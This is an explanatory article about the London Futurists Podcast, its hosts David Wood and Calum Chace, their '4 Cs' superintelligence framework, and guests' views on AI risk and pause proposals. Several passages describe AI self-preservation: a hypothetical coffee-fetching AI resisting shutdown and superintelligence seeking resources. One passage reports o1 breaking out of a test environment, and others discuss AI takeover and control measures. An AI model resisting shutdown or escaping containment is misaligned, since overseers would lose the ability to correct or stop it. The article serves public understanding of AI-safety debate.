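# The London Futurists Podcast, hosted by David Wood and Calum Chace

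## What is the London Futurists Podcast, and how has it changed since 2022?

The London Futurists Podcast is a British interview series about artificial intelligence and other technologies that its hosts, David Wood and Calum Chace, expect to change society. The two began it in August 2022, and by late October 2026 London Futurists listed 137 episodes. In most episodes the hosts talk to one guest, usually a researcher, author or company founder. AI is the main subject, but the hosts have also covered ageing, hydrogen cars, brain preservation and conspiracy theories.

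A few terms come up often on the podcast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The technological singularity is the point at which AI passes human intelligence and change becomes very hard to predict. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The economic singularity, Chace's own term, is the time when automation leaves most people unable to earn a living from jobs, so that society needs a new economic system.

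### The group and the hosts

The podcast is named after London Futurists, a group that was holding public meetings about the future years before the podcast began. Wood chairs the group and has organised more than 200 of its meetings, according to IMDb's *David Wood*. The group's website has videos dating back to at least 2014 and a syllabus of 24 subjects, which starts with learning how to learn and ends with "ultimate futures". Its stated mission is "Serious analysis of radical scenarios for the disruptions ahead." The group argues that nobody can forecast with certainty how technologies, economies, politics and cultures will affect one another, so people should think through several futures, including bad ones, rather than rely on a single prediction.

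Wood's background is in software. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and did doctoral research there in the philosophy of science. He then spent about ten years at Psion, a British maker of pocket computers, and ten more at Symbian, which he co-founded in 1998 to build a smartphone operating system. By 2012, software from his teams had shipped on 500 million phones. After three years at the consultancy Accenture, he turned to futurism full time. He has written or edited twelve books, including *The Singularity Principles* and *The Abolition of Aging*. He is also executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation, named after the hoped-for point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy each year.

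Chace's route was longer and less technical. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, worked as a BBC journalist, and then had a long business career in marketing, strategy consulting and management. He largely retired from business in 2012 to write and speak about AI. His first novel on the subject, *Pandora's Brain*, came out in 2014, followed by *Surviving AI*, about superintelligence, in 2015 and *The Economic Singularity*, about jobs, in 2016. According to his biography on the podcast's pages, his time at Oxford confirmed his suspicion that science fiction is "philosophy in fancy dress", which partly explains why the guests include novelists.

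### What the hosts set out to do

Wood and Chace gave the series the theme "anticipating and managing exponential impact". Exponential growth is growth by repeated doubling. It looks negligible for a long time and then very quickly does not, and people who judge a technology during the slow phase tend to dismiss it. In January 2026, looking back over the run, London Futurists restated the three sub-themes from the start:

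- developing the skills of "exponential foresight";
- telling scenarios apart, by whether they are plausible and, separately, by whether they are desirable;
- supporting a community of people who practise this kind of foresight together.

The second is the most useful of the three because it separates how likely a future is from how desirable it is, two judgements that people often confuse.

The launch episode had no guest. Its published outline, on the London Futurists site, begins with AI and with smartphones as an example of what technology can do. It then covers why change that seems obvious in hindsight takes so long to arrive, and lists poor planning as one reason. The outline also includes a joke about the future people expected: "We were promised jetpacks. Instead, we got omniscience." About 17 minutes in, the hosts reach the claim on which the project is based, that technological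 development is not deterministic and that it contains dangers. The outline qualifies the first part of that claim two minutes later, describing technologies as double-edged swords that "might be somewhat deterministic."

The qualification matters less than it may seem, because the word "managing" in the theme makes sense as long as the course of technology is partly open. If it were wholly fixed, foresight could only help people prepare for it. The outline ends with a call for more positive stories about the future and a description of the hosts as excited by technology "but realistic".

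### Format, pace and subject

Chace's website describes London Futurists as a weekly, audio-only show with episodes of around 30 minutes and a style that is "not confrontational". According to the site, the hosts aim to get beyond platitudes and "future porn". Episodes have become longer over time. Those from February and March 2023 ran from 31 to 38 minutes, while 35 of the 50 episodes from number 81 to number 130 lasted 40 minutes or more. The longest of those 50, a four-way conversation with the hosts of another futurist podcast, lasted 56 minutes.

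The description "weekly" is more out of date. The averages below are based on release dates from the London Futurists entries in two podcast directories and, for summer 2026, from a London Futurists listing.

| Period | Episodes | Average time between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 1 to 29 | about 7 days |
| 8 March 2023 to 7 May 2024 | 29 to 81 | about 8 days |
| 7 May 2024 to 2 January 2025 | 81 to 105 | 10 days |
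| 2 January 2025 to 7 January 2026 | 105 to 127 | about 17 days |
| 7 January to 22 April 2026 | 127 to 128 | 105 days |
| 22 April to 9 September 2026 | 128 to 136 | about 18 days |

The podcast stayed close to weekly for well over a year and a half after its launch. The main slowdown came in 2025, when the hosts published 22 episodes. They took a break at the start of 2026, right after an episode reviewing the series, and kept to the slower pace when they returned.

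The podcast's subjects followed the news. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the podcast launched, and by March 2023 it was in the episode titles. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, discussed how the House of Commons was reacting. A week later, the hosts spoke to Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics. They discussed, among other things, whether the methods people use to address bias and privacy in existing systems would also work for alignment in AGI. The hosts have kept returning to that question.

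Four of the five episodes between 23 April and 11 June 2025 dealt with threats to human survival or ways to restrain dangerous AI. The stocktaking episode of January 2026 covered a wider range of topics. Its recommended reading included a report that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, an account by the AI company Anthropic of a spying campaign run largely by an AI, and a stem-cell result from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences.

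The series then narrowed its focus, and seven of the ten episodes from April 2026 onwards are about economics. Most of these discuss what happens when people can no longer live on wages. London Futurists introduced several of them as part of a continuing "investigation" into the economic singularity. Individual guests had discussed the subject in earlier episodes, but this was the first long run in which the hosts pursued a single question, which came from Chace's book.

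### Beyond AI

Longevity is the largest of the other subjects, and the episodes on it mix respectable economics with some very speculative medicine. Andrew Scott of the London Business School, a guest in May 2024, argues that countries should plan for longer healthy lives instead of thinking of themselves as ageing societies with too few workers supporting too many pensioners. In January 2025 Wood and Chace interviewed two longevity activists, Kenneth Scott, 82, and Helga Sands, 86.

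Five of the 25 episodes from number 77 to number 101 are about brain preservation. Most of the field practises cryonics, cooling the brain or the whole body to a very low temperature after death in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. Jordan Sparks, a former dentist who founded Oregon Brain Preservation, mainly uses chemicals to fix the tissue instead. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne, argued that a person continues to exist for as long as the connectome (the full set of connections between brain cells) survives, and that preserving it is already cheap enough to offer to nearly everyone. Better storage could not settle the first claim, which is about personal identity. Nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain.

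Guests on energy have included Amory Lovins, who co-founded the American energy institute RMI in 1982 and has argued for efficiency for five decades, and Hugo Spowers, whose company Riversimple builds hydrogen cars. The cars are light and have a separate motor for each wheel. They use a small fuel cell, which combines hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity and water, and supercapacitors, which store energy. Riversimple plans to lease the cars rather than sell them, so that it benefits from making them last. When Spowers was interviewed in July 2025, the company was 24 years old and had not yet earned revenue.

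A month later the hosts interviewed Jonah Messinger, a physics doctoral student at Cambridge, about cold fusion, the claim first publicised in 1989 that nuclei can fuse at relatively low temperatures. Most physicists regard the original claim as refuted. The episode notes in London Futurists acknowledge that many people think only cranks still work on it, but suggest there are "good reasons to keep an open mind". The hosts' non-confrontational style gives an unfashionable case a fair hearing, but listeners who want the case against it must look elsewhere.

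The podcast tends to discuss politics in connection with technology or the environment. James Ball, a journalist who worked on *The Guardian*'s coverage of the Snowden leaks, discussed his book on the American conspiracy theory QAnon, whose online spread he compares to a pandemic. Matt Burgess, an economist at the University of Wyoming, talked about climate change and the causes of populism.

### The technoprogressive episodes

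In July 2026 Wood and Chace added a second theme, technoprogressive politics, alongside economics. London Futurists and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, were due to hold a conference called "The Technoprogressive Opportunity" in London on 19 and 20 September, and the podcast invited some of the speakers on beforehand. Technoprogressives welcome powerful technologies, including those that would extend life or enhance the human body, but believe that democratic politics must guide them and spread their benefits. They differ from libertarians, who would leave that guidance to markets, and from people on the left who distrust the technologies themselves. Supporters drew up a Technoprogressive Declaration at a conference in 2014 and updated it in 2017.

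The first of these guests was Matteo Rossi MacDermant, a philosopher of technology from the University of New Mexico who hosts the show *Bread and Robots* and teaches an online course in "technoprogressive worldbuilding". MacDermant's themes overlap heavily with the economics strand. They include universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, and how to direct technology toward shared abundance and away from corporate exploitation.

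Pat Kane, a Scottish writer and musician, and Indra Adnan, a therapist and author, appeared in August. Unlike most guests, they start from how people organise themselves rather than from what machines will be able to do. Since 2017 they have run a project, now called The Alternative Global, that began with the question "If politics is broken, what's the alternative?" The further reading for their episode leans toward local self-organisation: community-owned renewable energy, devolution, and networks of neighbourhood groups.

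### The hosts' interests, and the audience

These episodes also advertised an event run by London Futurists, which Wood chairs, and the IEET, where he is a board member. Such overlaps are common on the podcast, and the hosts are mostly open about them. Wood asks guests about rejuvenation research and also leads the LEV Foundation, a charity that promotes it. He is an adviser to SingularityNET, an AI developer, as well. His biography, which appears with the show in every directory, lists both roles.

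The podcast most plainly disclosed its hosts' ties to Conscium, a start-up that studies machine consciousness, in July 2024, when two of Chace's colleagues from the company were guests. According to the episode notes, Chace was Conscium's marketing chief and Wood was one of its advisers. The podcast disclosed the connection again in May 2025, when the head of a non-profit that Conscium had seeded stood in as co-host. Episode 137 discussed *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, in which Chace and Ted Lappas, Conscium's chief technology officer, gather 26 chapters on whether AI systems are or could be conscious.

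In one commercial arrangement, the cryonics company Tomorrow Bio offered new customers 30% off a subscription until 15 September 2024 if they had heard the July episode with its chief executive, Emil Kendziorra. The notes mention no payment to the podcast, but an interview that comes with a discount code is unlikely to include hard questions about whether the product works.

It is hard to tell how many people listen to the podcast. By late December 2025, eleven people had rated London Futurists on Apple's British podcast store, giving it an average of 5 out of 5, but such a small group may mostly be fans. On 11 May 2026, it ranked 93rd in Apple's British technology chart, according to a podcast-data site, but a rank on one day cannot be converted into a number of listeners. Neither listing includes download figures or an independent review, and the podcast's home page has no audience figures.

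## What do the hosts expect from superintelligence, and where do they differ?

Chace and Wood both take seriously the prospect that someone will build a superintelligence, and neither thinks people could command one that had its own goals. Chace doubts that anyone can permanently stop the development of superintelligence, and he hopes it will choose to treat people well. Wood calls that kind of trust naive and wants a global pause before anyone builds AGI.

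The hosts share a framework, Chace's "4 Cs", which names four possible outcomes. In Cease, people stop developing advanced AI. In Control, they keep command of it. In Catastrophe, it ruins or destroys humanity, and in Consent, it decides to let humanity flourish. The hosts debated Cease and Control in *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (16 June 2023) and the other two in *Catastrophe and consent* (21 June 2023), both without a guest. The episode notes list most of the arguments without attribution, so the hosts' own articles are a better guide to what each of them believes.

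### Cease

In *The Four Cs*, an article written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chace calls a permanent worldwide ban implausible. He accepts that governments might impose one in the West and in China, where companies develop almost all advanced AI. But he argues that the computing power $1,000 buys has grown exponentially for decades. If it keeps growing, rogue states, criminal organisations and "errant billionaires" will be able to afford a project that only the richest companies can afford today, and the ban would have to stop all of them forever.

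Cease got a more favourable reception on the podcast. According to London Futurists' *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, the hosts discussed why it looked more credible than it had a few years earlier and whether it might serve as a "Plan B". They cited dictators who had decided against acquiring or using very risky weapons. Those cases show that rulers sometimes restrain themselves, but a ruler who gives up a weapon knows roughly what it would have done, whereas AI keeps producing profits and useful discoveries until it becomes dangerous, and nobody knows where that point is.

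Wood has since moved much further towards Cease. In *A bump on the road* (November 2024), he argued that world leaders share an interest in constraining AI that could become catastrophically dangerous. Nine months later, in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), he wrote that his views had "evolved". His priority was now to pause the development of any new AI that could lead to a self-improving AGI, rather than to work out how to govern AGI as it arrives. He knew the governance approach well, because he was reviewing a book on it at the time and had helped to write the 22 questions at the centre of the book's research.

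He put the chance of a pause at about two in three, which he called a ballpark estimate. One online commenter answered with 1%, and another said a pause was impossible. Wood replied that powerful companies in both China and the US already comply with government controls, and that small laboratories are unlikely to have enough computing power to reach a new level of capability first. He also pointed to the 1980s, when research on nuclear winter helped to change attitudes among American and Soviet leaders. He proposed five steps:

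- make the danger undeniable, so that it gets urgent public attention;
- find the bottlenecks in AI production, such as the few companies with unique roles in making cutting-edge chips;
- set up independent monitoring and tamper-proof ways to shut systems down remotely;
- show that people can still have the benefits they expect from superintelligence;
- start with simple agreements among a few countries and build on them.

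The nuclear parallel is weaker than Wood suggests, because two governments held nearly all the weapons and both kept thousands of them. His point about small laboratories is better, but it only partly answers Chace. Scarce computing power limits who can build AGI first, so a pause could work for some years, until that power gets cheaper. Wood wants the pause to last until the world can be highly confident that any AGI will be beneficial. If that takes decades, his pause becomes the moratorium that Chace thinks cannot hold. Much of their disagreement depends on whether safety research can provide that confidence before computing becomes too cheap for a pause to work.

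In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) also argues that many people tolerate the risk from superintelligence because they see it as their only chance of escaping death from ageing, which kills around 100,000 people a day. He thinks they would be in less of a hurry to build it if scientists showed that existing AI could help them treat ageing. He therefore asks readers to fund an experiment that combines eight treatments in middle-aged mice. The programme's goal is to at least double the mice's remaining lifespan. An earlier round with four treatments fell short of this, although the treatments' effects did add up.

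Wood runs the LEV Foundation, which is doing the experiments, and the article directs readers to its donation page. He calls the link between ageing and AI risk a hypothesis. His evidence is arguments he has often heard, and he concedes that profit, geopolitics and prestige also make developers reckless.

### Control

Chace hopes researchers succeed in controlling superintelligence but finds it implausible that they will, asking, "How could an ant control a human?" This is hard to reconcile with his argument elsewhere that alignment research, sensible regulation and informed public debate together give humanity a strong chance of a good future.

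The ant comparison is about intelligence, but on the podcast the hosts concentrated on agency, meaning whether a system has a will of its own. If a superintelligence has agency, Control seems impossible, so they asked whether engineers could build one without agency. One complication is that goals produce other goals. The hosts' example was a badly configured superintelligent coffee fetcher. In the usual version of this example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Researchers call such sub-goals "convergent instrumental goals" because very different final goals lead to the same ones. Wood (2025) argues in *The Oligarch Control Problem* that a superintelligence with any goal at all would try to preserve itself and acquire resources for purely logical reasons, without any evolved instinct.

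In November 2025 Wood called for a different kind of advanced AI, one that lacks autonomy, volition and inscrutability. One of his examples was "Scientist AI", the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not act. Wood compares the change to the move to clean energy. People resist giving up cheap dirty fuel, but they switch happily once clean power costs less. He expects AI developers to switch too once safer systems can deliver the cures and inventions that people want from AGI.

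The comparison assumes that the safer systems will be competitive. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues against this assumption, claiming that systems able to act for themselves will be more capable and more valuable. London Futurists recommended the essay alongside Bengio's proposal in August 2026. The hosts raised a version of this worry in 2023, that bad actors might add agency to a superintelligence to improve its performance, and ordinary companies have the same motive. Wood says that transparency and non-autonomy are not "silver bullets".

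Wood fears that even if humans keep control of AI, the few people who own near-AGI systems, whom he calls oligarchs, would gain power over everyone else. This could happen even if they weren't especially bad people, because each would have reason to fear an attack from the others and would put their own security first. The 4 Cs have no separate category for this outcome, in which humans control AI but most people have no say.

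### Catastrophe

A superintelligence might dislike people, fear them or not care about them. Chace imagines it rearranging "some basic facts about the world", such as the oxygen in the atmosphere. It could do this without being conscious, as long as it had goals that were inconvenient for humans. Humans might give it such goals by mistake, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Chace compares humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose survival depends on human decisions they have no part in.

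He still rejects the view that Catastrophe is almost inevitable. "We simply don't know what a superintelligence will think and want," he writes, but he adds that denying the risk is irresponsible.

According to London Futurists' *Catastrophe and consent*, the hosts also discussed accidents with much simpler machines. A single technical fault had stopped automated passport checks throughout the UK. Automated controls on the Boeing 737 Max had caused two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, that killed everyone aboard. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, used his own judgement when an automated system reported incoming nuclear missiles. These cases suggest that automation can do great harm once people depend on it for something vital, and that it helps to have someone present who is allowed to disbelieve the machine. They provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would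 turn on people.

Wood thinks disaster is possible with or without a pause but much more likely without one. He gives a one in twelve chance that the world will be relatively unchanged by 2045. That leaves eleven in twelve for either catastrophe or what he calls "sustainable superabundance", a future with more than enough for everyone. He does not expect rival superintelligences, or the oligarchs, to keep one another in check, because each might fear the others and a brief technical lead could tempt one to strike first.

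### Consent

In Chace's last scenario, a superintelligence decides that people are harmless and of some value, and perhaps helps them to flourish. The outcome he finds most hopeful is that humans merge with the machine, probably by uploading their minds into it. "We would no longer be human," he writes, but people would live as long as they wanted, with "unimaginable powers of understanding and enjoyment".

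The June 2023 discussion included a reason to consider Consent the most likely outcome, but this is hard to reconcile with another point made there, that an AGI's motives are inscrutable. London Futurists listed two ideas that might favour Consent: an AGI might find humans endlessly fascinating, and it might see collaboration as a self-evident virtue. Both are predictions about what an AGI would value, and anyone who thinks its motives are inscrutable has little basis for making them. The hosts also asked whether it might instead find human culture "shallow and uninspiring". Chace's ignorance about what a superintelligence would want is a fair reason to deny that Catastrophe is inevitable, but it is an equally good reason not to rank Consent first. Ruling out Cease and Control doesn't help, because there is still no way to divide the probability between Catastrophe and Consent.

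Not knowing a superintelligence's final goals may even strengthen the pessimists' case. The argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on what those final goals are, because energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose. People would be safe only if the superintelligence's goals happened to include them, or if harming them would hinder those goals more than help. Chace's chimpanzee example supports the same conclusion, since chimpanzees are endangered even though most people would call them harmless and of some value.

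Chace is more cautious in his article than the podcast's phrase "most likely" suggests, writing that a superintelligence will help humans "if we are fortunate". The hosts also discussed a reason to keep working on a "moonshot" solution for Control, which would make sense for anyone unsure that Consent will come. Wood, by contrast, wants nobody to build an all-powerful AI until people are sure that it will respect human flourishing in every case.

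### From superintelligence to AI agents

By 2025 the hosts were paying more attention to systems already in use. On 29 July they released *AI agents, AI safety, and AI boycotts*, a joint episode with Peter Scott, a former NASA computer scientist who hosts the podcast AI and You. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by reading email or using other software. They discussed the security of agents, AI's effects on social cohesion, and how to decentralise control of AI. The episode's further reading covered cybercrime, online misinformation, and EchoLeak, an attack that could work without the user clicking on anything. None of these dangers requires superintelligence, and several come from people using AI against one another.

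In London Futurists' *Anticipating 2026*, released that January, each host picked events from the previous year that might signal larger changes ahead. Superintelligence was still a topic, and the reading list included Chace's article *The Road To Superintelligence*. It also included an essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick on the "jaggedness" of AI, which is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Jaggedness complicates the 4 Cs, which treat the arrival of superintelligence as a single event. A system could be dangerously good at hacking, for example, while still worse than people at many other tasks.

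The hosts have made few forecasts precise enough to check. In an interview with Mixed Migration Review (2019), Chace predicted that machines would be well over 100 times faster within a decade and a million times faster in 30 years. He expected them by then to have overtaken humans in intelligence and made half of us unemployable. Both speed figures match a doubling every 18 months. The deadlines are 2029 and 2049, so neither prediction has failed yet. The later date now looks cautious by the hosts' own standards, since in 2023 they were discussing why timelines had shortened, and in 2025 Wood wrote that superintelligent AI could pose catastrophic risks "within years".

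Wood gives no separate deadline for his two-in-three estimate for a pause, although the diagram it comes from extends to 2045. No global pause was in force by the end of 2026. The hosts asked Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US about a pause in December 2025, and they were still recommending Wood's argument for one in August 2026. Alongside it they listed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, and a BBC report that President Trump was considering AI controls after hacking incidents involving OpenAI. Both suggest that the political will Wood is counting on had grown.

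### Could a machine be conscious?

Chace's hope of merging with a superintelligence depends on whether a computer can have experiences, a question the podcast has pursued since at least 2024. If it cannot, an uploaded mind would be a very good imitation of a person but would experience nothing.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gave the hosts a reason to worry about that. London Futurists' *What's it like to be an AI* began with a line from his 2021 book *Being You*, that it is "life, rather than information processing" that "breathes the fire into the equations". The episode's further reading included autopoiesis, the idea that a living thing continually produces and maintains itself, which a computer program does not do. If consciousness depends on being alive, making AI more intelligent will not make it conscious. Seth later developed his doubts in *The mythology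 of conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, according to the Ri Science Podcast's *The science of consciousness*.

Nicholas Humphrey, a psychologist who has studied the evolution of consciousness for more than fifty years, was the guest in London Futurists' *Can AI be conscious?*. The episode was recorded shortly after the death of his friend, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and began with a discussion of their differences. Humphrey was the first person to demonstrate blindsight in monkeys. An animal with blindsight has damage to the visual part of its brain but can still respond to objects, apparently without any experience of seeing them. If brains can process information usefully without experience, a machine's abilities are poor evidence that it is conscious. But blindsight doesn't show that machines can never be conscious. Humphrey's book *Sentience* is subtitled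 "the invention of consciousness", and engineers might in principle be able to copy what evolution invented.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, is more concerned with how people will react. PRISM's *Henry Shevlin* (2025) reports that he began by studying animals because he thought researchers had neglected the tools for judging whether fish feel pain or honeybees have conscious perceptions. In London Futurists' *Anticipating an Einstein moment in the understanding of consciousness*, the hosts highlighted a 2024 paper in which he suggests that public attitudes may change quickly as people form closer relationships with AI. He also warns that people may trust machines too much because they tend to see human qualities in them. Many people could therefore treat AI systems as conscious before scientists know whether they are.

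Misjudging whether machines are conscious would be harmful either way. In the Seth episode, the hosts warned of "mind crime", in which people create conscious machines without realising it and then enslave, torture and kill them. People may also give up things that matter to protect machines that feel nothing.

Wood separates consciousness from understanding. In September 2026 he published, with approval, ChatGPT's answer to whether AI lacks "true understanding". The answer distinguished between having a useful internal model of the world, which current systems do to some degree, and having conscious experience, which is still an open question. ChatGPT is not a neutral source on this subject, but the distinction is sound. It also supports the hosts' shared view that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious.

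Consciousness might still affect how a superintelligence behaves. The publisher's description of *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, which London Futurists discussed in October 2026, suggests that consciousness could largely determine what superintelligence does to humanity. One chapter asks whether the first superintelligence should be conscious. A machine that could suffer might better understand why suffering matters, but humans can suffer and have sometimes treated other animals cruelly. The book also covers tests for consciousness, whether a mind needs a body, and the needs of digital minds.

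### Conscium and PRISM

Both hosts have a stake in this subject through their roles at Conscium. Chace and Ted Lappas, his co-editor on the book, co-founded the company. In February 2025 it published an open letter warning that conscious AI systems might suffer, and in March it launched a non-profit, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM). The Shevlin interview was also the first episode of PRISM's podcast, which Shevlin now presents with Chace and PRISM's chief executive, Will Millership.

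Conscium also works on checking that AI agents behave as intended. The notes for the Peter Scott episode link to this work, and the reading for *Anticipating 2026* included an article by Chace called *Why AI Agent Verification Is A Critical Industry*. Chace may well be right about that, but he helped to found a company in the industry. Chace and Lappas's book on machine consciousness ends with a "Conscium Manifesto", according to its contents list. The hosts do invite people who doubt that machines will ever be conscious, such as Seth. Even so, Conscium benefits when the public treats machine consciousness as an open and urgent question, and the podcast regularly presents it as one.

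## What have guests argued about the risk from AI and how to reduce it?

Most guests who came on the podcast to discuss the dangers of advanced AI think those dangers are serious, and several want governments to limit its development. They disagree about when the limits should start and how anyone would enforce them. A few guests think the danger is remote, or that existing systems deserve more of the attention.

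### How serious is the danger?

People in the field often sum up their view of the risk from AI in one number, p(doom). In London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?* (2024), an interview with the author Darren McKee, the hosts defined it as the likelihood that superintelligence will prove catastrophic for humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

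| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", with no definition |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% | existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | 5% (median) | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment within 100 years |

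Yampolskiy's figure is from that article, and Amodei's and Hinton's are from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls any such number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has also been a guest, ran the survey in the last row with her colleagues. In late 2023 they collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *P(doom)*, a Wikipedia article, describes the version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit. The mean answer was 14.4%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. When Grace's team asked about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. One cause can't be more likely than all causes together, so the wording clearly affected the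 answers. The answers are also three years old. At the time, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

McKee recommends separating how risky a very capable AI would be from how soon it will arrive. In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), an interview on another podcast, he pointed out that someone might expect such an AI within five years and still think it would do no harm. A single question about both would hide that view. He thinks everyone is guessing to some extent, although some guesses are better than others, and suggests combining surveys, leading researchers' views and forecasting sites. One such site, Metaculus, was predicting AGI by about 2030 at the time.

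McKee doesn't think people need a detailed story of how AI would defeat them. He would lose to the best chess program, even though he couldn't say which moves would beat him. The analogy is fair as long as the two sides are opponents, but it doesn't show that an AI would be humanity's opponent.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who discussed human extinction on the podcast in spring 2025, has reviewed the possible causes of extinction, from asteroids to engineered diseases and AI. Events that could kill everyone are either very rare or have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases the way an insurer would.

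Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dislikes p(doom) for other reasons. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argues that the number should depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI works. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

### Understanding and motivation

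Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has an argument for pessimism that does not depend on a numerical estimate. It is based on the difference between an AI knowing what people want and wanting it too. He discussed the argument in London Futurists' *The AI disconnect* in June 2025, and he and Yudkowsky set it out that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals, and many different motives could lead to the same good scores. A more intelligent system will understand its trainers' wishes better, but that understanding helps it score well whatever its motives are. So neither its understanding nor its good behaviour in training shows how it will act once it has more power and options.

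The book's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for how well they reproduced. People now understand this and still use contraception. The hosts had already discussed this kind of mismatch in *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos* (2023), along with a more hopeful example, the taming of wolves into dogs that pose no threat to people. Dogs show that selection can produce reliable motives, but breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and dogs were never clever enough to stop them.

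Another guest, Otto Barten, made a similar point when one of the hosts asked whether a conscious AI might be safer because it would have common ground with people. Humans know more or less what ants want, he said, but still build a road when an anthill is in the way.

The notes for the Soares episode link to a report that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment during safety testing. It did so to complete a hacking task its testers had set, so the incident is better evidence of weak containment than of hostile motives.

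Soares's conclusion is also narrower than his book's title suggests. When he was asked on Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, if developers build it with anything like today's methods and understanding. His answer leaves open the possibility that people could build it safely after learning much more, and several other guests want to give researchers time to learn.

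### Can development be stopped or limited?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wants AI development to stop now. London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?* quotes the group's website: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." Under this rule, developers would have to show that a system would not cause a disaster before building it, rather than critics having to show that it would. Elmore, who used to research the welfare of wild animals, has also written that a pause is the only safe approach to digital sentience. If nobody knows whether a system can suffer, a pause avoids creating one that does.

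One objection to a pause is "hardware overhang", which Elmore discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. If chips keep improving while training stops, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ends. The objection is strong against a short pause that covers only training, and weaker against one that also limits chips or lasts until safety research has caught up.

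The PauseAI movement is best known for its protests, including one by 30 people outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One of the hosts worried that disruptive protests can turn the public against a cause, as he thought the climate group Just Stop Oil's had. Barten, formerly active in Extinction Rebellion, replied that people are responsible for their own reactions, but agreed that activists who are nearly certain of a backlash might do better to try something else.

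Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has a longer plan. He presented it in London Futurists' *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* (2024). "A Narrow Path" has three phases:

1. **Safety.** Governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They ban AIs that improve other AIs or can escape from their environments, and they license the development of powerful models.
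2. **Stability.** Countries set up international institutions to keep the ban in force, so that no state or company can gain by breaking it.
3. **Flourishing.** Researchers develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and engineers use this to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

The bans in the first phase target ways an AI might become superintelligent before anyone noticed. Miotti also worries about "unbounded" systems, whose abilities their makers cannot predict. The third phase is the most uncertain because it depends on a science that does not yet exist and may take more than 20 years to create. Miotti has continued to argue for the ban, comparing the AI industry's lobbying with the history of tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

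Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands, wants countries to sign a treaty now that would restrict AI only when it became dangerous. He published the proposal with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in March 2025, and two months later explained what would trigger the restrictions in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). They would apply if an AI was close to causing a major disaster, such as a loss of human control, and researchers had not conclusively solved alignment. An international network of AI safety institutes would decide whether both conditions were met. If they were, the signatories would pause the dangerous training runs.

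Barten does not want developers to make that judgement. He has worked as an engineer, and thinks engineers give almost all their attention to the problem in front of them. AI developers also own shares in their companies, and academics want to publish before their rivals.

The condition makes the treaty easier to sign, because a government that believes AI will never become dangerous gives up nothing by promising to stop if it does. It also fits the view of Barten, who supports PauseAI's work but said that even as king of the Netherlands he would find it hard to order an immediate pause, because AI was probably not yet dangerous enough and had large economic benefits.

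The trigger only works if there is some warning. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, Barten wrote that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might allow developers to reach AGI within a few months of training. That is a good reason to have a treaty ready, but tests of existing models might not reveal that such a jump was coming, so the trigger could come too late. Barten told the hosts that he hoped progress would be gradual. One host expected long arguments over whether a company had tested its AI properly.

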